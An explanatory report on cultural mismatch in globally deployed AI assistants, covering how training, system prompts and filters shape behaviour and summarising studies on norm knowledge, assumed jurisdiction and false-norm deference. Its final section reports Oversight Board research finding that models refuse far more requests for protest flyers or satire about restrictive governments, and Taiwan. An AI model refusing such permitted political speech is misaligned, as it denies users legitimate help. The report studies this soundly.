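# Culturally Localised Norms for Globally Deployed AI Assistants

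## What does it mean for an assistant to conflict with local norms?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a product that people talk to or give tasks to. Each runs on a foundation model, a large trained model that can be used in many different products. Their developers offer much the same assistant in nearly every country, to people who differ over how to turn down an invitation, what to serve a guest, what one may say about a king and when an employer may dismiss someone.

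A local norm is a shared expectation, in a place or community, about what one should or should not do. A cultural mismatch occurs when an assistant behaves differently from what the people who hold the norm expect. Calling this a mismatch doesn't settle whether anyone should fix it. Suppose an assistant helps a young woman write a letter breaking off an engagement her parents arranged. People in her village may be shocked by the letter, but she asked for the help, and her country's law may well protect her right to end the engagement.

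### How an assistant comes to behave as it does

Five things shape an assistant's reply, roughly in this order: training data, post-training, the system prompt, filters and the user's instructions. A company can vary behaviour by country at any of these points, though some cost far more to change than others.

A developer first trains the foundation model to predict text across a vast collection of writing, so what the model learns about weddings, courts or table manners depends on who wrote about them, in which language and how often. Indic languages typically make up about 0.01 per cent of the training data of large mainstream models, according to *Aligning AI with Culture* in Communications of the ACM. Because this stage of training is the most expensive, a company normally trains one model for the whole world rather than a separate one for each country. Models with a very different mix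 of data tend to come from other organisations. BharatGen, an Indian government initiative, for example, trained its own model from scratch, with Indic languages making up a quarter of the data.

Post-training is further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves, including how blunt it is, what it declines to do, and how it handles politics. Developers show the model example conversations and reward the answers they prefer. Norms enter through the people who write and rate the examples, and through the guidelines those people work from. OpenAI publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The models do not fully match it, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the text and cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right answers in training for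 the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations. This is more likely with customs that few of the example conversations covered.

At this stage a company can also make a localised variant of the assistant, adapted to one country or community. OpenAI was reportedly working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology conglomerate, on a ChatGPT tuned to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates (eWeek, *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, 2026). Post-training a variant costs far less than training a new foundation model, but somebody has to test the variant separately and redo the work when the underlying model changes.

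The system prompt takes much less work to adapt. It is a set of standing instructions that the deploying organisation gives the model before the user writes anything, and users usually don't see it. That organisation may be the developer itself, or a bank or ministry that pays to use the model. A line such as "the user is in Kenya; give prices in shillings and answer legal questions under Kenyan law" takes a minute to write, and the organisation can replace it with a different line for another country.

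Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and block or replace what they catch. A company can turn one on for a single country by checking the user's network address. Filters can be crude, so one triggered by a ruler's name will block a history lesson as well as an insult.

The user comes last, and can ask for a different tone, a different language or another country's rules. The user writes these instructions, but the company decides whether the assistant remembers them a week later and whether the model receives the user's location.

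These sources of instruction can contradict one another, so a developer needs an order of precedence. OpenAI (2025) set one out in the Model Spec with five levels:

- root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
- system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change
- developer instructions, from the companies that build on the model
- user instructions
- guidelines, which give way even to a hint from the context

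Much of OpenAI's Model Spec consists of defaults, which apply when neither the user nor the deploying company has said otherwise. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for instance, has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of precedence stayed fundamentally the same. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI says that localisation may not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Adaptation to a country therefore mostly affects the Spec's weakest rules.

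An outside observer cannot tell from an assistant's reply what caused it. Suppose an assistant in Jakarta will not suggest a wine to go with dinner. Post-training may have made it cautious about alcohol, a supermarket may have written a system prompt that rules out the subject, a filter may have blocked the word, or the user may have mentioned last month that she does not drink. Each cause would produce the same reply but call for a different remedy. A review body (an institution that examines an assistant's behaviour and is separate from the team that built it) would have to find out which explanation is true before recommending anything.

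### Law, norm, value and style

People often use "local norms" to mean any of four things that call for different treatment. For example, a pregnant employee in Osaka might ask an assistant to write an email telling her manager that she will be taking leave.

When an employee emails her manager to ask for leave, the law sets how much leave she can claim and how much notice she must give, and the state enforces those rules. Whether she addresses the manager by surname and title, and whether she apologises to her colleagues for the trouble, are matters of norm. Getting these wrong has no legal consequences, but people in the office may think less of her. The apology reflects a value, a general idea of what is good or important, which here is the weight a person should give to the group against her own needs. Two people can share that value and disagree about whether it demands an apology. Whether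 the email runs to one paragraph or three is probably a matter of style, where a poor choice only irritates the reader.

The boundaries between norms, laws and style are not fixed. Many norms are also laws, and some things that look like style in one language are norms in another. For example, German, unlike English, has both a formal and a familiar word for "you", and a stranger who opens with the familiar form can give offence.

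OpenAI's documents have long separated some of these things. Its first published Model Spec, in 2024, named "social norms" and "applicable law" as two things to respect, and OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists language and accent, local law, and cultural norms and values as separate parts of being locally relevant. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec adds a default on following relevant social norms and retires most of the detailed guidance on style, leaving style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The distinction between style and norms affects which German "you" an assistant should use. If the choice is a matter of style, the assistant could copy whatever the user seems to like, but if it is a norm, the assistant has a reason to start with the formal word and wait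 for an invitation to drop it.

Laws, norms, values and style require different kinds of evidence. A lawyer can usually establish what a statute requires. Establishing a norm requires finding out what people in the community expect of one another and how they react to a breach. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Style needs little investigation because the user can correct it with a one-sentence instruction.

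### Norms between people and norms for an AI

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms between people, such as how to treat a guest, from norms for the AI, such as how it should address the person it is talking to. An assistant only needs to know about the first kind, and goes wrong when it gives bad advice about them, but it has to follow the second kind in its own manners. The distinction matters because an assistant can do well on one kind and badly on the other. For example, it might describe Japanese politeness accurately in a tone that a Japanese reader finds rude.

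People do not always want a machine to treat them the way they treat each other. Some users expect more deference from software than from a shop assistant, while others find human courtesies from a machine absurd or even offensive. Many Muslims, for example, regard returning the greeting "peace be upon you" as a religious duty, but believers may reasonably disagree about whether software should return it and whether it should use the same words. Older etiquette offers little guidance on this.

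The distinction is less clear when an assistant acts on someone's behalf. If it writes to a landlord or a mother-in-law for someone, the recipient will judge the message by the norms that apply between people and will blame that person for any rudeness. As assistants take on more of these tasks, more of those norms will apply to what they do as well as what they know.

### Six kinds of mismatch

The examples below are invented.

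1. The assistant does not know the norm. Asked for an eightieth-birthday present for a grandmother in Taipei, it recommends a handsome clock, a gift that in Chinese calls a funeral to mind.
2. The assistant knows the norm but follows another default. It can explain that a junior employee in Seoul does not call a director by his first name, and it still opens the employee's email with "Hi Minjun".
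3. The assistant applies the norm too rigidly, or as a stereotype. A user in Kolkata, a city famous for its fish, asks for a dinner menu and gets only vegetarian dishes because he is Indian.
4. The assistant assumes the wrong country's law or institutions. A Mexican employee asks in Spanish about dismissal and gets Spain's rules.
5. The assistant's ordinary behaviour breaks local law. A user in Bangkok asks for a rude limerick about the king and gets one, as a user in London would, although insulting the king is a crime in Thailand.
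6. The assistant applies one country's restriction to people elsewhere. A student in Toronto asks for help with an essay on critics of the Thai monarchy and gets a refusal, because the developer made the shared model avoid the subject to satisfy Thai law.

A refusal here means any response that declines the task or avoids doing what the user asked, including a polite change of subject.

One way to distinguish ignorance of a norm from a contrary default is to ask the assistant about the norm directly. If it answers correctly, giving it more text about Korean offices will probably achieve little, while an instruction to use Korean forms of address might be enough. The Mexican employee's case may not involve ignorance either. The model may have accurate information about Mexican labour law but have treated the language of the question as a sign of the country.

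Repairing one mismatch can produce another. An instruction to pay more attention to Indian culture might spare one user a beef recipe while the man in Kolkata still gets lentils. The two Thai examples conflict in the same way, and the outcome depends on where the developer intervenes. Post-training the shared model applies the Thai restriction to users in Toronto too. A filter that works only inside Thailand doesn't affect Toronto, but it gives people in Bangkok less than everybody else gets. Whether that is acceptable is a separate question from whether the assistant breaks Thai law.

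### Why "the local norm" is hard to pin down

A country usually has several local norms on the same question, though the term "local norms" suggests just one. For example, a 24-year-old woman in Istanbul might ask an assistant for help telling her family that she is moving in with her boyfriend. Her friends would think little of it, her grandparents might consider it a disgrace, and her parents might privately not mind as long as the neighbours never found out. In every large country, people's views on such matters differ by region, religion, class, sex and age, and these divisions shift within a decade or two.

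The word "norm" can mean what most people do or what most people think one should do. Imagine a city where everyone agrees that dinner guests should arrive at eight, but nearly everyone arrives at nine. An assistant that tells a visitor to come at eight has reported the expectation correctly, but she will arrive before her host is ready.

It also matters who states the norm. Ministries, clergy, community elders and campaigners all speak for "our culture", and each has something to gain from a particular version of it. A national norm may be only the majority's, and minorities may not share it. Local norms are still real. Many grandmothers in Taipei, for example, do consider a clock a bad present. But a claim about a local norm is incomplete without an account of who holds it and whether others nearby reject it.

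Country, language and culture also have different boundaries. Spanish is an official language in some twenty countries, each with its own labour law, while Nigeria alone has about 500 languages. French is a poor guide to life in Senegal. Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, told Communications of the ACM that people there are likely to see content from a major model through the French language and the lens of colonial history. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) calls command of many languages "necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence".

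Suppose a woman in Berlin writes to an assistant in Turkish, first about her lease and then about her cousin's wedding. German law governs the lease whatever language she uses, and the assistant should reply in Turkish. But the wedding could follow the customs of her grandparents' town in Anatolia, those of Turkish Berliners, or the couple's own taste, and neither her location nor her language reveals which. The etiquette depends on a community that the assistant may have no way to identify. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation. The assistant can safely ask which country the flat is in, but some people who would welcome a wedding planner asking how religious their family is would resent the same question from a machine.

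## How well do assistants know and follow local norms?

Naming the country should help an assistant that cannot otherwise tell where its user lives. Researchers have tested how much models know about a named country by comparing their answers with surveys of people there, and a few have examined what models write in ordinary conversation. Most of these tests used the model alone, without the system prompt, filters or memory of a finished product, so a finished assistant may do better or worse than the results suggest.

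### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on everyday behaviour. It uses an existing survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario puts one of 15 behaviours in one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating in each society, five times per scenario, then did the same with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

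The models did well within a single society, where their estimates across the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey averages at .83 to .87 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation). But a model can score well on this measure by reproducing judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that shouting in anger is usually worse than talking.

The models did much worse on the differences between societies. Eriksson and colleagues found that, for each scenario, the models' estimates spread only 43 to 49 per cent as widely as the societies' actual average ratings. Part of the spread in the survey is noise, because a typical average rests on only 54 ratings, and correcting for this raises the figures to between 47 and 54 per cent. So if people in one country rate a behaviour one point above the world average, a model will typically put them about half a point above it, assuming it gets the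 direction right.

Assistants' estimates of local norms often don't match how those norms differ between societies. When researchers compared the estimates with survey results across societies, one scenario at a time, the average correlation was between .23 and .33, or up to .40 after correcting for noise. A correlation of .33 means that the estimates account for about a ninth of the variation between societies.

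Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlations averaged .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for swearing, but only .12 for bargaining, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity than in ordinary conduct, though with only 15 behaviours this is tentative. Testing an assistant only on behaviours such as kissing in public would probably overestimate its knowledge of local norms.

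Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. The fourth, Claude, gave answers closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. The models' default answers matched Americans' actual survey answers less closely, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th nearest.

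Models made smaller errors on more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. This weakens the evidence that models do worse on poorer countries.

The models were also poor at tracking change. For 26 of the societies, comparison with an earlier survey from 2000 to 2003 showed which behaviours had become more acceptable. The models got the direction of change right for 46 to 65 per cent of scenarios, and only Gemini beat the 56 per cent that always answering "more acceptable" would have scored.

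The survey's respondents were mostly students and averaged 28 years old, so it provides little evidence about what a 70-year-old farmer expects. This skew probably doesn't explain the models' errors, because when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its estimates matched the students' answers hardly any better.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), a separate test using broad values, found the same flattening. The models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly all of the six value dimensions.

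### Norm violations in open conversation

When people ask an assistant for advice or a piece of writing, its reply can break a norm that no one mentioned. Cheng and colleagues, who distinguish norms between people from norms for the AI, built an automatic test for such violations. They took norms from NormAd, a collection of etiquette from 75 countries, and generated 40 prompts for each norm. The prompts varied the kind of request, whether the country was named, and how the norm came up. Some pushed the model towards breaking the norm, others required it to take the norm into account without being told to, and a control group was unrelated to the norm. One language model then identified the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the reply violated them.

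The table shows how often the judge found a violation.

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms for the AI, country not named | Norms for the AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The choice of model mattered far more than whether the prompt named the country. Naming the country improved Gemini's advice about norms between people but barely changed how well its own replies followed local norms. Claude did slightly worse when the country was named. All three models violated fewer norms for Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than for China or South Korea.

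Cheng and colleagues designed some of the prompts to provoke violations, so these percentages are not the rates that ordinary users would see. They also left checking the judge model's verdicts against people's to future work. This is a serious gap because, if models underestimate how much societies differ, the judge may miss the same things as the model it is judging. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

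Assistants may also find it harder to follow local norms when they act than when they converse. Bagheri Nezhad cites a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents showed markedly weaker cultural and social awareness when browsing live websites than in simpler tests. Booking a restaurant or writing to a landlord is closer to that kind of task than to answering a questionnaire.

### What the language of a question changes

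Users reveal their language when they write but seldom state their nationality, so it would be convenient if a model that improved in Danish also moved closer to the views of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether this happens in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. Writing in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and naming no country, they asked models to imagine surveying a group of random people on a topic and to produce the replies. They then compared the share of imaginary respondents in favour with real opinion in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

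Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' language skills in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with how closely the models fit local opinion. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma model, those with better language skills fit local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among three successive OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the fit got worse as language skills improved. A third family, OLMo, added in the published version, was also inconsistent. Five of the original six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion when writing in Dutch, and three were closer to American than to Danish opinion when writing in Danish. None showed this American bias in Portuguese. The best fit was a correlation of only about .4. Fluent Dutch is therefore poor evidence that a model reflects Dutch values, although Gemma's results suggest that the two can improve together.

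Language has a stronger effect on which country's law a model assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, without naming a country. They gave each prompt to seven models in English and Chinese under three system-prompt conditions, for 2,520 responses in total. An annotator who did not know which model wrote each response recorded which country's rules it described.

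Without a system prompt, the four American models answered for the United States alone in 29 per cent of English responses and for China alone in 43 per cent of Chinese ones. For the three Chinese models, the figures were 16 and 62 per cent. Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5 per cent of all English responses assumed the United States and 53.3 per cent of all Chinese responses assumed China. A milder instruction to answer "directly and concisely" did not have this effect.

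For a given language, all seven models tended to give the same country's rules, wherever their developers were based. So a Chinese speaker in Vancouver who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance may well get China's rules from an American product. Wang and Suresh recommend that the assistant ask where the user is, or say at the start which country its answer covers. Their prompts were bare phrases, and real users usually give more context, so the percentages measure the models' defaults, not how often people get the wrong law. The audit covered only two languages. A Mexican employee who asks in Spanish could face the same problem, with more countries' laws to confuse, but these results don't show how often.

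#### Whether the local language helps

For everyday norms, using the local language helped a little. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the survey languages of 16 societies, the correlations rose by .04 to .12. The models' estimates also spread more widely, which closed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in spread. But in a closer check on Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra differences matched the real ones more closely in only two of the four models.

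In a study of emotions, by contrast, models did worse in Spanish than in English. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants in an earlier experiment, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans gave higher ratings to those that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. The researchers told the models to answer as someone from Mexico, Chile or the United States, using Spanish for the first two.

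All six models rated emotions that tie people together above other emotions for both groups, which was right for Latin Americans but wrong for European Americans. Most models also rated European Americans as more expressive overall than Latin Americans, but the human study found the opposite. When the researchers asked the Mexican and Chilean questions in English instead of Spanish, all six models came closer to the human pattern. The researchers suggest that the models encode knowledge of Latin American culture better in English than in Spanish.

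Another possible explanation for some of the improvement is that models use a six-point scale differently in Spanish and English. In the main experiment, the two groups' questions were in different languages, so comparing the groups also meant comparing the languages. Every change in the models' scores after the switch came from one of these comparisons.

Tests that don't use a rating scale give English some support. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, asked seven models to write short texts in 13 languages about, for example, a person from China having dinner. They measured how specific and varied the foods, books or clothes in the texts were, and how many of them came from the right country. The models tended to do better in English. In one example the English text mentioned Peking duck, while the Arabic one had rice and grilled meat. (A model that serves every Chinese diner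 Peking duck would also score well on coming from the right country, if not on variety.)

Telling a model which culture to answer from seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The instruction brought the answers closer to those of people in the country than switching language did, and doing both worked no better than giving the instruction in English. Even then, the models stayed too close to their defaults to represent the range of human answers. A user in Santiago who wants advice that fits Chile should probably say so, in whichever language is easier.

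### Why the mismatches arise

The causes roughly follow the order in which developers build an assistant. The evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

#### Uneven training data

Wang and Suresh cite figures showing that only about 8 per cent of the text used to train Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English. They suggest that phrases such as "income tax" in English text often appear alongside American agencies and laws, while the Chinese equivalents appear alongside China's. A model trained to predict text would then answer a question about tax by referring to the institutions that usually appear with those words. This would also explain why questions in English more often got general or comparative answers, since people in many countries write in English.

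The amount of text about a culture only partly explains how well models know its norms. In the emotion study's most basic comparison, the models misread European Americans, about whom they have plenty of data. What people choose to write about probably matters too, because few people write down what their neighbours think of reading a newspaper in company. Bagheri Nezhad concludes from a review of more than 50 papers that the quantity of data remains one of the strongest predictors of performance, but that other technical choices contribute. One is tokenisation, the way a model splits words into pieces, which one study linked to a preference for Western names and things in Arabic text.

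#### Post-training towards one set of raters

Rystrøm and colleagues point out that many developers have American crowd workers rate the model's replies, so post-training may pull a model towards American preferences whatever language it is using. They chose Danish and Dutch partly to test this idea. Most text in each language comes from a single country, so a model that learned its values from that text should express Danish values when it is using Danish. If it still expressed American values, that would suggest they came from post-training, which is mostly in English. The Dutch results fit the post-training explanation, the Danish results were split, and the Portuguese results showed no pull towards American values.

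Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that post-training could also explain why their models favoured friendly emotions, if raters reward replies that sound warm. None of these studies compared the same model before and after post-training, which would be the obvious test. Wang and Suresh say their audit cannot separate the effects of training data, human feedback, translation and hidden instructions from the provider. Post-training is a plausible cause, but it is less well established than training data.

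#### Language as a stand-in for place

When a user doesn't say where she is, the language of her message is often the model's only clue, and it is a poor one if many countries share that language. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested five models against data from 107 countries and territories. They also write that many people need English for work without wanting to convey American values.

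Eriksson and colleagues had survey answers to the same Arabic questionnaire from Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which let them compare two countries that share a language. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries in either Arabic or English, even though the prompt named the country. So models rely on language when they aren't told the user's location, and they also have too little information about local norms to answer accurately when they are told. A company can reduce the first problem by giving the model the user's location, but that won't help with the second.

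#### Knowledge that the model doesn't use

Sometimes a model has the right information but still gives the wrong answer. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the reference guide behind the scenarios, Indonesians don't open gifts straight away, so the host should put the present aside. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, three fairly small models whose inner workings they could examine.

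The models picked the right option in 76 to 87 per cent of cases when given the country and two options, but gave the right answer in only 58 to 75 per cent when they had to write advice in their own words. Guessing could account for most of this gap, so it does not necessarily show that the models failed to use what they knew. A model that can write the right answer 58 per cent of the time and guesses at random otherwise would pick the right option 79 per cent of the time. Llama wrote the right answer 58 per cent of the time and picked the right option 76 per cent of the time. For the other two models, the same calculation comes within about two percentage points of the actual results.

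A second experiment gives better evidence. Arif and colleagues added a false statement to the prompt, such as a claim that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. The share of correct written answers fell to 18 per cent for Llama, 16 for Gemma and 43 for Qwen, lower than when the prompt named no country. Llama still answered correctly in only 25.5 per cent of the scenarios it had got right when given just the country's name, and Gemma in 17.6 per cent.

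The researchers then blocked access to the false sentence at a few of these two models' middle layers. Layers are the successive stages in which a model processes text. On the same scenarios, the share of correct answers rose to 66 per cent for Llama and 73 per cent for Gemma. Blocking the sentence at every layer raised the share further, but that is much like deleting the sentence. The partial block is more informative because it shows where the statement takes effect and that the correct knowledge was still available. True statements entered at the same layers as false ones, and the models did little to check either against their existing knowledge.

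How often the models deferred to a false norm depended on how the prompt presented it. They resisted it in at most 7.5 per cent of cases when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, but in 43 to 91 per cent when the user expressed doubt about it. An assistant that searches the web is therefore vulnerable to travel sites that get a custom wrong, because the error comes with a source.

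Teaching the models more correct norms improved their ordinary answers but made them even more likely to accept false norms. Training them on examples that corrected false claims raised the rate at which they resisted such claims to between 85 and 92 per cent, but lowered their performance by five to seven points when the claim was true. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may also dismiss someone describing a real custom of their own community.

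CultureLens also supports the finding about defaults. When the prompt named no country, the models' written answers were 22 to 26 points more accurate for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries. Naming the country cut that gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country did, which suggests that their default was already close to the United States.

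### How far the tests can be trusted

Many tests of cultural fit give a model a questionnaire designed for people and treat the answers as its values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the answers often reflect how the questionnaire is presented instead. They put 180 opinion questions to five leading models and changed only the presentation, such as by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with a number rather than the full text of an option. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. A finding that some model is "closer to Germany than to Japan" may therefore not mean much.

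Khan and colleagues also found that a model's fit with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its fit on others, and that even carefully optimised instructions to answer as someone from a given culture produced erratic patterns unlike those of real people. They re-examined an earlier study that had made models choose between outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold up once indifference was an allowed answer.

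The objection is most serious for studies that ask a model to report its own or a character's attitudes, including the emotion study. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tried a second format, in which the model chose between two options instead of rating each emotion separately. This changed every model's answer about which group was more expressive. Four that had been wrong or had shown no clear difference now correctly chose Latin Americans, while the two that had been right now chose European Americans. Five of the six models still misread European Americans, so that result looks more reliable. The advantage of English over Spanish is less reliable. It shows that a company shouldn't assume a Spanish version suits Latin America better, but not that English generally works better.

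Rystrøm and colleagues avoided direct questions about values, but the models' answers to the same topic still varied far more than resampled human data did. That much variation could hide a real connection between language and values. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its fit with local opinion better than its language skills did. The results support the claim that language skills don't guarantee cultural fit, but they don't establish how closely the two are related.

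The finding that models flatten differences between societies holds up better. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models for estimates that could be right or wrong, rather than opinions, and also tried a more direct question and a 0-to-100 scale. The estimates varied too little in every combination of model and wording, and the correlations across societies stayed between .21 and .33. The researchers had also publicly registered the prediction of too little variation before testing three of the four models. But they didn't try reversing the scale, one of the changes that caused trouble in the other study. It is also unclear whether newer models will do better. GPT-5.4 scored no higher than GPT-5, but it ran without the extra reasoning that GPT-5 used.

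The objection mostly does not apply to the jurisdiction audit, because a person read each answer and noted which country's rules it described. The effect went in the same direction in all seven models under all three conditions, but its size varied. American models assumed the United States in 29 per cent of English answers under one condition and 70 per cent under another, so no single figure describes how often chatbots make this mistake.

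Studies of free text come closer to real use, but they need a person or a model to judge the text. In the CultureLens study, human annotators agreed with the two judge models on about 86 per cent of labels, which makes its results more reliable than the violation rates from Cheng and colleagues. The form of the test can also change the conclusion. Bagheri Nezhad describes work by Kabir and colleagues in which open questions led to different findings from multiple choice, because a fixed list leaves no room for partial knowledge or for plausible answers that aren't on it.

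Almost all of these tests treat a country as having one set of norms, which is common in the field. Bagheri Nezhad reports that Wu and colleagues surveyed 105 tests of cultural fit and found that most concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. An assistant could pass all of these tests and still give bad advice to members of a minority, or to a young woman in Istanbul whose friends and grandparents disagree about whom she may live with.

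## Do assistants apply one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere?

There is some evidence of real cases like that of the invented student in Toronto who couldn't get help with an essay on the Thai monarchy. Most of it comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which Meta created to review its content moderation decisions and funds through a separate trust, asked ten models to criticise governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about places that punish such criticism, compared with 14 per cent for places that don't, though every request came from Australia. The gap is well supported, but its cause is unknown, and the wording of some requests makes it less clear that the gap affects users in other countries.

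### What the Board asked

The Oversight Board picked five jurisdictions it calls restrictive and five it calls permissive. The restrictive ones, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, have laws against criticising those in power and actively enforce them. The permissive ones, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place the Board chose four targets of criticism: a high office such as the king, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

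It then used seven prompt templates. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three required a yes-or-no opinion, one each on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

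The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the Board sent each prompt to each model five times. It sent all the prompts in English, in March 2026. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. The Board reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and turned off those services' safety filters. Its system prompt told the model only to be helpful and to follow the user's instructions exactly.

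To label the refusals, people first classified 1,090 responses by hand. The Board used these to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each template, and ran them on the whole set. Two reviewers then labelled each of another 390 responses without seeing the classifier's label or each other's. The classifiers matched the final human label 97 per cent of the time, missing five refusals and wrongly labelling five other responses as refusals. Mislabelling is therefore very unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

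The Board defined refusal broadly, including a flyer that was neutral about its target, a limerick with nothing negative in it, and an opinion that weighed both sides without choosing. This definition makes sense for measuring whether users got what they asked for, but it treats a tame limerick the same as a flat "I can't help with that".

### Where the gap appeared

The gap appeared only in requests for critical material.

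| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyers and satirical limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

The Oversight Board also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets. The Board estimated that the odds of refusing to write a flyer or limerick (refusals divided by compliances) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 3 to 27, and a wide interval is expected with only ten jurisdictions. Most of the models that refused at all refused flyers more often than limericks. For China, the models refused 45 per cent of flyer and limerick requests combined (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*).

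Taiwan was the exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive ones. Averaging the Board's figures across the ten models gives a refusal rate of about 24 per cent for Taiwan and 11 per cent for the other four permissive places. Taiwan's law can't explain this, because people there are free to criticise their government. Perhaps the models treat anything close to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive, but the Board didn't test that.

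The report's figures for individual models call for caution, because the model names in the table comparing Taiwan with the other permissive places are probably in the wrong order. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 per cent for Taiwan, but according to the text, it never refused to write critical material about anyone. The table and the text also differ on the other Gemini model, both DeepSeek models and GPT-5.2. The numbers match the text if the models are relisted in alphabetical order. The safest figures to use are the aggregates, which don't depend on the names, and those for the Claude models, xAI's Grok and Meta's Llama, which stay the same in either order.

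Claude Sonnet 4 (the report's shorthand for version 4.5) refused 16 per cent of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59 per cent about restrictive ones. Among the permissive places, it refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 per cent about the other four. Claude Opus 4 refused more often everywhere, including 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and 47.5 per cent about the other four. Each Taiwan percentage rests on about 40 responses. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any place. The text also reports no refusals for Gemini 3 Flash and nearly equal rates for permissive and restrictive places for GPT-5.2, so a developer can evidently build a capable model without the gap.

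#### What the models said when they answered

The models refused opinion questions equally often for both groups of places, but the opinions they gave differed. They were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Their written reasoning suggests that these positions are consistent, since it often cited human rights as a reason not to support a restrictive government and danger as a reason not to protest against it. Of the 232 responses that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57 per cent mentioned risk in the reasoning, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such responses about permissive places.

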